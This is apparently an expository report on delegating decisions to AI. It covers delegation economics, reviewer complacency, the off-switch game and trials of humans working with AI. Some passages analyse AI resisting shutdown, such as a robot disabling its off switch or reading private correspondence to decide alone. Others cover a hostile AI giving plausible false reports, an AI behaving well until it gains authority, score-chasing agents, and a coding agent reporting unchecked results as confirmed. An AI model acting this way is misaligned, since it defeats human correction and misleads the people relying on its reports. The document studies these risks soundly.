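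Giving the subordinate formal authority encourages him to investigate, since the boss cannot overrule him, but she loses control of the choice. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate, and those on which she can trust him. She should keep decisions on matters she already knows well. Even if she keeps formal authority over everything, she loses real authority when she has too many subordinates to supervise or too little time before each decision. A clinician who has to approve hundreds of AI outputs in a shift loses real authority in the same way.

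Aghion and Tirole also describe *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later, at some loss. She steps in only when the project would harm her interests more than reversing it would. A human on the loop has this kind of authority, which becomes less useful as actions become harder to reverse and useless once they are irreversible.

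The benefit of delegation in this model is greater initiative. This doesn't easily apply to software, which doesn't need an incentive to investigate, so the case for delegating to an AI has to rest on its accuracy, speed or cost. Delegating to an AI still involves a loss of control. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. Some of that authority belongs to the vendor, whose training limits what the system will recommend. Park calls this "stacked delegation". Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that instils a vendor's values, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to.

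### Take the advice or hand over the decision

An organisation could ask the better-informed party for advice and make the decision itself. But an adviser with different interests has a reason to distort the advice, so a sensible listener discounts it. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An expert knows the right figure but always wants 10 more. If the owner lets the expert decide, the budget is always 10 too high, a squared error of 100. If she ignores the expert and picks 50, the average squared error is about 833.

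Taking the expert's advice works better than ignoring him but worse than delegating to him. The owner can't believe a precise figure, because the expert would inflate it. He can credibly tell her only whether the right budget is below or above 30, and she then chooses 15 or 65. When the right budget is exactly 30, the expert wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he has no reason to lie. The average squared error is 308, about three times the error under delegation. Delegation remains the best choice until the expert's bias reaches about 29, when it becomes worse than ignoring him.

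Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that delegating to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. For AI, much depends on whether the system shades its advice to influence the decision. A program that scores mammograms does not inflate its scores because it expects the radiologist to doubt them. If the advice is honest, the principal can correct for any known bias and has no need to give up control. Dessein's argument for delegation therefore applies less to simple classifiers than to systems that might tailor their reports to get a particular decision.

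Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, find a case in which the decision-maker does better by keeping control, even with a strategic expert. The expert chooses what to investigate, and the decision-maker can see that choice. An expert with the final say studies what he prefers, but one who has to persuade the decision-maker may study what she needs to know, because otherwise she would largely ignore him. The result depends on her being able to see what he investigated, which suggests that people who take an AI's advice should be able to see what information it used.

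Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That seems to count against human approval of AI decisions, since an approver holds a veto. But later economists disagreed about how general Dessein's finding is, as Hu and Lei (2022) recount in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*. Marino (2007) showed that a veto can be better under other assumptions about preferences and probabilities. Mylovanov (2008) showed that it does as well as the best form of delegation if the principal can choose what happens after a rejection. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018) strengthened Dessein's conclusion.

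Hu and Lei add a case in which a veto is the best arrangement. A policymaker gains 1 from a suitable policy, loses 3 from an unsuitable one, and gets 0 from changing nothing. A mild policy and an aggressive one are equally likely to be suitable, and only an adviser knows which is. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one, and 0 from no change, whichever policy is suitable. If he decides alone, he always picks the aggressive policy, and the policymaker loses 1 on average.

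Suppose the policymaker commits to approving every mild proposal and half of the aggressive ones. Either proposal is then worth 1 to the adviser, so he has no reason to misreport. If he tells the truth, the policymaker gains 0.75 on average. But the commitment is hard to keep because she has to reject half of the aggressive proposals even though she knows they are suitable. An approver who judged each proposal on its merits would give the adviser a reason to misreport again.

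### How a better AI can make people less careful

These models treat the reviewer's skill as fixed, but catching errors takes effort, and a good AI reduces the reward for it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. An AI finds the employer's best option with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. A person finds their own favourite option with probability e, which rises with effort. If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI fails. A person with the final say tries at least as hard as they would under the AI, because their work matters whenever it succeeds. Under both arrangements, the person's effort falls as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

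Suppose the employer's best option is worth 100 to the employer and the person's favourite is worth 90. The person values the employer's best option half as much as their own favourite. With the simplest cost of effort that Athey and colleagues consider, the person succeeds with probability 1 − E if the AI has the final say, and 1 − E/2 if the person has it.

| AI's success rate | Person's success rate, AI has final say | Value to employer | Person's success rate, person has final say | Value to employer |
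|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 100% | 90 |
| 40% | 60% | 72 | 80% | 80 |
| 80% | 20% | 84 | 60% | 86 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 | 55% | 90 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% | 95 |

A mediocre AI makes the employer worse off than having no AI at all, because the person loses more attention than the AI makes up for. The person should have the final say until the AI's success rate reaches 87.5%, and the AI should have it after that. (The paper also gives a shortcut formula which implies that in this case the AI should always decide, but it has a fraction upside down. The table uses the paper's basic payoff formulas.)

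Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may want to deploy a less reliable AI than it could, or even one whose proposals the person dislikes enough to do their own research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) repeats the point that holding back investment in AI reliability can be rational. But the size of the effect depends on how strongly effort responds to the AI's quality. In this example, an unaided person always succeeds and readily gives up effort. If effort responds only weakly, a better AI always helps. The AI in the basic model also never makes a confident mistake, because it either finds the best option or reports that it found nothing. Reviewers usually face a harder problem, since a wrong output looks much like a right one.

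*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models that problem. A worker can submit the AI's output unchanged, and the chance of noticing an AI error depends on the worker's effort. The paper cites Bastani and Cachon's 2025 finding that under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive rises rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose that a firm pays reviewers only for correct final decisions, and that careful checking catches 40% of the AI's errors but takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 per case. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, checking raises the chance of being paid by two percentage points, so the firm has to pay at least $50 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the firm has to pay at least $250. Reviewers in experiments often give little attention to checking an accurate AI, and they may be responding to their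 incentives.

Rewarding workers for checking the AI's output seems a better remedy than making the AI worse. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can hand a task to an AI with or without verifying the result. In the model, a small reward for observable verification widens the range of workers who check and narrows the range whose use of AI lowers quality, although the benefit varies with workers' abilities. The weakness of this approach is that an employer can observe whether a worker opened a file and how long they spent on it, but not whether they thought about it.

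### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether an AI would accept a person's final say if it could avoid it. The game is between a human and a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

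Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and dropping the action is worth 0. A faultless human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a faultless human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

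People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 20 = 6 − 14q.

This falls below 0, the value of dropping the action, when q exceeds about 0.43. The robot therefore defers even to a very unreliable human in this case, but the human must be more reliable as the robot becomes more confident.

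| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and it does worse by waiting if the human ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

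*The Off-Switch Game* also analyses a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. That assumption favours oversight, since such a person still stops most disasters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that this pattern of error is typically unrealistic, as are the bell-shaped beliefs the first paper gives the robot. It finds that five statistics determine the robot's best choice, whatever the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error. The basic logic still holds, but there is no general guarantee that the robot will defer.

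Making an AI very unsure of itself could make it more likely to defer to humans, but also less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at picking which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A more serious objection is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the example above could find out whether the action is good by reading the human's correspondence. Doing so is worth 6, compared with 4.6 for waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a discussion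 of a closely related worry, the "problem of fully updated deference", in which an AI that has learned all it can about what people want has no further reason to defer to them.

If the robot pursues the human's good and has read the evidence correctly, the human is better off when it acts alone. But people want an off switch mainly in case the robot has misunderstood its goal, and then its calculation that it no longer needs supervision is also wrong. The game is most convincing as advice to designers to build systems with calibrated doubts about their objectives, because such systems have less reason to resist correction. It doesn't predict how existing systems will behave, because their training may not give them the human's good as a goal or the right amount of doubt about it.

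### Hidden aims and shared failures

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, note that the classic economic models assume the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers, which she usually doesn't when the agent is an AI. They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if learning its beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences among all the available actions. Almost no agent meets that condition. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement. For example, people sensibly use financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees. The agent may also have options that a person lacks, which can make delegation more valuable or more dangerous. The proofs assume that both parties are perfectly rational, which neither people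 nor current AI systems are.

A good record does not reveal an AI's aims. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the patient needs it and −1 otherwise, and not treating has a payoff of 0. An AI sees an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how many in each group need treatment. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it. If the AI reports this honestly, only that group is treated, and the average payoff is 0.4 per patient.

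A hostile AI can report instead that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctors already know. They treat the whole larger group, and the average loss is 0.6. Without the AI, they would treat nobody, for an average of 0. If the AI could only be honest or hostile in this way, using it would be better than not using it only if the chance that it was honest exceeded 60%.

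Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause wrongful treatment of at most that 1%. The limit works less well when about half of patients need treatment, because a false report about either group can then be plausible. Fudenberg and Liang assume an AI that knows the truth and wants to do as much harm as possible, so their results give the maximum harm but little information about the likely amount.

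Organisations could also adjust an AI's authority as evidence accumulates. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes acting on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, and changing the weight as the AI's measured reliability changes. In Dixon's simulations, this method did better than five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the validated process did better. Averaging suits decisions about amounts, such as how much to invest, but not yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to perform surgery. An AI that behaved well only until it had enough authority would still gain that authority under any such scheme.

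The review arithmetic also adds up decisions as if they were unrelated. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each make one decision a day with an AI that errs 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 20 hospitals make an error on a typical day. If the hospitals share one model and its errors coincide, all 1,000 make an error on 2% of days and none do on the rest. The average is 20 errors a day in both cases. But if the damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous errors, because hospitals can no longer cover for each other, the expected damage is almost 50 times as large when the errors coincide.

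Individual organisations have little reason to pay for protection against this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that buy AI capacity and verification. Verification makes AI agents less inclined to chase a measured score instead of doing useful work. The firms' owners don't necessarily buy too little of it if there is no risk common to many firms. When many firms do share a risk, verification also makes losses across the economy less likely, and the model implies that moving a little of every firm's spending from AI capacity to verification would make society better off overall.

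When the same fault affects many decisions, human review can be far more valuable than simple arithmetic suggests, or almost worthless. If 1,000 reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of noticing the fault, at least one will almost certainly notice it, and a single warning could stop the remaining faulty decisions. But if they all rely on the same misleading explanation from the same model, they may all miss it.

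## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two combined

An experiment can show whether a person and an AI achieve complementarity only if it measures how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together do on the same task. Many studies leave out the AI's score alone, so they can detect only augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that reported all three scores. On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

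### The pooled result

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for research published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They kept original experiments, in English, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two combined, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. This left 74 papers describing 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or scored it in several ways, so they yielded 370 comparisons, known as effect sizes.

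Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points around their average, that is a shortfall of 2.3 points. They did better than people alone, with a g of +0.64, or a gain of 6.4 points on the same test. The gain may be an overestimate, because there were signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found that AI helped people. There were no such signs of bias for the shortfall.

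The "better party" is whichever did better in that particular experiment, which an organisation choosing a system doesn't know in advance. Picking the winner afterwards also slightly overstates its performance, since the higher of two noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. A hospital that cannot tell whether its doctors or its AI are more accurate therefore has a better case for combining them than the average result suggests. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. The article recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

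The results varied far more than chance would explain, and much depended on which party was stronger and on the type of task.

| Experiments | Pair against the better party (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
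| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One experiment in the collection tested different tasks while keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

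That is probably only part of the explanation. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on hotel reviews and by only 9 on birds, yet the first result counts as a loss and the second as complementarity. People who were already more accurate than the AI needed only a small improvement to reach complementarity, as in the clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues compared.

Still, participants seem to have been better at judging the AI's answers on birds than on hotel reviews. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would have been correct on 95% of birds and 88% of reviews. The pair's accuracy was within 5 percentage points of that limit on birds and 19 points below it on reviews.

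Only about 10% of the effect sizes came from creative tasks. The average gain on these tasks could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to share because a person can supply the idea for a picture or a document and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person chose between them. Only three experiments gave each party separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

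Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the pooled result applies mainly to AI used as an adviser.

### What the referees objected to

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' comments as *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the paper covered only 25 studies and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. After the referees criticised its narrow scope, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the new experiments and tripled the number of papers.

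One referee argued that average performance is the wrong measure because hospitals and courts keep people involved out of concern about rare, severe errors. The referee added that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system, and that researchers tend to pick tasks AI does well, which makes it harder for a human-AI pair to show an advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues responded that future studies should weight errors by how serious their consequences are. They also wrote that comparing the pair with people alone is appropriate when the stakes are high.

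The average result cannot rule out that human review helps by catching rare AI errors. That possibility isn't evidence that people actually catch them, though, and experiments of this kind are too short to test it. If an AI makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 cases, there is only about a 3% chance that it will appear in a set of 30.

The pooled studies also exclude tasks that a person or an AI can't attempt alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses a related experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated each person's ability alone and with an AI. They found that people with the AI improved even on questions that neither the person nor the AI could solve alone. Those who gained most on questions the AI could answer also tended to gain most on questions it couldn't. Copying the AI's answers could explain only the gains on questions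 it could answer.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most participants in the pooled experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (being told the right answer after each case). Only ten papers included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

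With feedback, the pair's average g against the better of the person or the AI alone was +0.12, and without it −0.17. Both figures are compatible with no effect. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with g at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31, a clear shortfall, without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. Without feedback, a plausible explanation of a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing.

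This is stronger as a criticism of the experiments than as evidence that feedback produces complementarity. The +0.30 estimate has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48 and rests on 24 effect sizes from at most four papers. None of the experiments compared people who got feedback with people who did not. The papers with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other features one at a time. In three studies with data on each case, they found that people moved towards a more accurate AI over time if they had useful signals about its accuracy.

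Even if feedback works, people in many jobs get little of it. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may learn about the cancer years later or never. Hospitals could train radiologists with the AI on old scans with known outcomes, but the radiologists would learn only how the AI performed on those scans.

### Handing over more of the work

Few experiments vary how much people delegate. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) did this by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social science. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a study's original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two further tests of that study's conclusions.

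The human-only teams could not use AI, and the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people could not read the article, code or data themselves. They uploaded everything to ChatGPT and followed its guidance, running its code on their own computers if ChatGPT could not run it.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
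| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-led arm does not show how well ChatGPT would have done alone, because people still wrote the prompts and ran some of the code. It also does not show what well-informed supervisors can do. These researchers had formal authority over the work but little real authority, because they could not see the material they needed to judge it.

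AI assistance brought no clear benefit, and the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The evidence that ChatGPT made them less vigilant is mixed, because the organisers knew in advance of certain errors in some of the papers, and the assisted teams missed about the same share of those as the human-only teams. On average, the three kinds of team missed 85% of the known errors. The participants also had little at stake, since they became co-authors of the study's paper however well they did.

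The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% describes older models. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems without human help on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6, working through the coding agent Claude Code, got 93.4% of the tasks right and fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right and fully reproduced 35.8% of the papers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents recovered a large share of published results from the text and data, without the original code.

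The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the papers and tasks were different. In both cases the researchers had checked beforehand that the results were reproducible, except for ten tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues included because data or code were missing. AI alone can now do much of the work that most AI-led teams failed at in 2024. But Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether the agents notice mistakes in the original code, which is where human-only teams had their largest advantage.

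On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code always reported correctly that it could not reproduce the result when it worked without the published paper. When it also had the paper, it did so only 63% of the time, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper. A person who delegates checking to such an agent could be told that a result is confirmed when nobody has checked it.

### Diagnosis with current language models

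In most medical trials that also scored the AI alone, people using AI did better than people without it, but no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial from 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so access to the model closed about an eighth of the gap.

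Later trials made the AI's contribution harder to ignore. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the doctor and a customised GPT system each gave a diagnosis. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. The preprint reports that the 70 clinicians' accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the two combined arrangements was not statistically significant.

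The AI's opinion was less independent when the doctor went first. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the researchers later examined 58 of the cases and found that the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, but in only 3% when it went first. The AI had instructions to reason independently, but apparently it followed the doctor anyway. A second opinion that copies the first adds little and may make a wrong diagnosis look better supported. Hospitals can avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

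*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) used difficult kidney cases and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. Doctors scored 37.2% without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The doctors rarely gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's suggestions, so most of the remaining gap between them and GPT-5 must come from correct suggestions they did not adopt. In this trial, automation bias reduced accuracy less than doctors' excessive reliance on their own judgment did.

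The doctors closed about half the gap in the kidney trial, and between half and two-thirds in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Both results are much better than in 2024, but they don't establish a trend, because the cases and scoring differed. The doctors without AI in the kidney trial also had no other resources to consult, which made the benefit of AI look larger.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), first posted in December 2025 and later expanded, includes an April 2026 test in which 101 US doctors wrote treatment plans rather than diagnoses. The cases came from real requests that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The score rewarded steps that experts had judged appropriate and penalised harmful steps and omissions, with more weight on serious ones.

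The doctors did better when they had AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some never used it, and those who did sent only 1.8 messages per case on average. They often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone.

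That hypothetical gain is real complementarity, and it arises partly because two treatment plans can be merged, whereas someone with two conflicting yes-or-no diagnoses has to choose one. The scoring may exaggerate the benefit. The experts rated harm to the patient and ignored cost, which favours long plans, and the automated grader penalised omissions heavily. In practice, a doctor who orders every test that either party suggests will waste some of the patient's time and money.

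Even the AI systems' unaided advice contained a potentially severe error, usually an omission, in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The advice needs checking, though not necessarily by a person. Wu and colleagues found that asking another company's model to review an answer worked better than asking a model to review its own, provided that the final reviewer was a strong model. A fair test of human review would therefore compare it with review by a second AI as well as with no review.

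Doctors may not have the advantage on unusual cases that Licklider expected people to have. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with PULSE, a system that combines a medical language model with a search of the scientific literature. The doctors' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, while PULSE's stayed about the same. Working with PULSE helped doctors correct some of their first answers and consider more possibilities, but it also led to some automation bias.

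### Forecasting

In forecasting, nobody knows the answer when people and models make their predictions, so a model can't have memorised it in training. Models still did worse than the best human forecasters in 2025. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that, on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, leading models did better than the site's general crowd but significantly worse than experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that AI systems also did worse than professional forecasters in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, though they improved steadily.

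*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared ordinary people, four models and people working with one of those models. The questions were live bets about economics, business and international relations on Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming scored forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, here multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 25.

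| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, slightly lower than people without AI and much higher than the models alone. Ming emphasises how much their results varied. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than any of the four models, while the nine who used it to check an existing guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. The successful group scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to take another person's perspective. Among people with AI, general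 intelligence did not predict accuracy.

The most striking result of this small pilot is fragile. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, so the study can't show that adopting the successful style would help anyone else. The difference between the successful group and the models' average was also not quite statistically significant. Ming does not say whether participants could look up Polymarket's odds, and anyone who copied them would have scored about 3.5. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers had almost twice its error, which is also odd. Timing might explain some of this, since forecasting gets easier as an event approaches, and Ming plans to control the time of each forecast in a larger study.

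Ming also tried a model that asked questions and withheld answers. 30% of people reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% before. But people inclined to copy the AI's answers could no longer do so, and their error rose to 14.9, about the same as for people without AI. A design that encourages thought can lower accuracy for people who would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. Users also rated the model only 1 or 2 out of 10.

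The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The study did not establish why accuracy improved.

### How the laboratory differs from work

Berger and colleagues report that all 370 effect sizes in the pooled research came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 came from single-session studies. Only two involved an AI that would act unless a person vetoed it, so this research contains almost no evidence about keeping a human on the loop.

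Short sessions could underestimate or overestimate how well human-AI pairs would perform after years of use. A radiologist who works with the same program every day might learn where it fails, as the evidence on feedback suggests, but might also stop looking closely after thousands of correct results. A session of 30 cases is too short for either to happen.

Stakes also matter, but their effect is hard to predict. Only 141 of the effect sizes came from experiments known to reward good performance. A doctor whose mistake could kill a patient has a stronger reason to check the AI's answer than a volunteer in an experiment does. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit may follow the AI against their own judgment, or ignore it, depending on which is easier to defend.

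The written cases in diagnosis trials put doctors at a disadvantage, because the doctor and the AI read the same text. At work, a doctor can examine the patient, notice that the history doesn't make sense and ask another question. Without this extra information, the doctor has few chances to make a justified override like the one in Meehl's broken-leg example. The written case also helps the AI because somebody has already worked out what is relevant.

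Finally, researchers need a standard to score answers against. They can check forecasts against what happened, but for treatment plans Wu and colleagues had to rely on experts, and they kept only cases in which every specialist reviewer approved the recommendations. That makes the scores more reliable, but it leaves out cases on which good doctors disagree. When two specialists would treat the same frail patient differently because one gives more weight to a longer life and the other to a more comfortable one, researchers have no correct answer for judging whether the doctor or the AI decided better.

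## Experiments on how well people check an AI's decisions

Someone who only checks a machine's work gets little practice at doing it, yet has to take over when the machine fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators who only monitor a plant lose the skill of running it, and they stop learning how it behaves because that knowledge comes from making adjustments and seeing the results. When they have to respond to an alarm, something unusual has probably happened, so they need more skill than when they ran the plant every day.

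Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned before automation, which their successors never had a chance to learn. She recommended regular turns at manual control or practice on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

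Checking can be hard even for people who keep their skills. If a computer decides faster than a person can follow, or from more information than a person can take in, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, because they gave up searching too soon. If reviewers of AI decisions behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of an AI's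 errors as it improves and its errors become rarer. Simple calculations of how many errors reviewers will catch assume that this share stays the same.

### Following wrong advice

In a classic experiment on automation bias, a computer aid made people worse at noticing problems in plain view. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges to monitor. Half also had an aid that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

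The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, and students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Psychologists call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed recommendations commission errors. Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing appears on the screen to prompt people to check.

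Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience offered some protection, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

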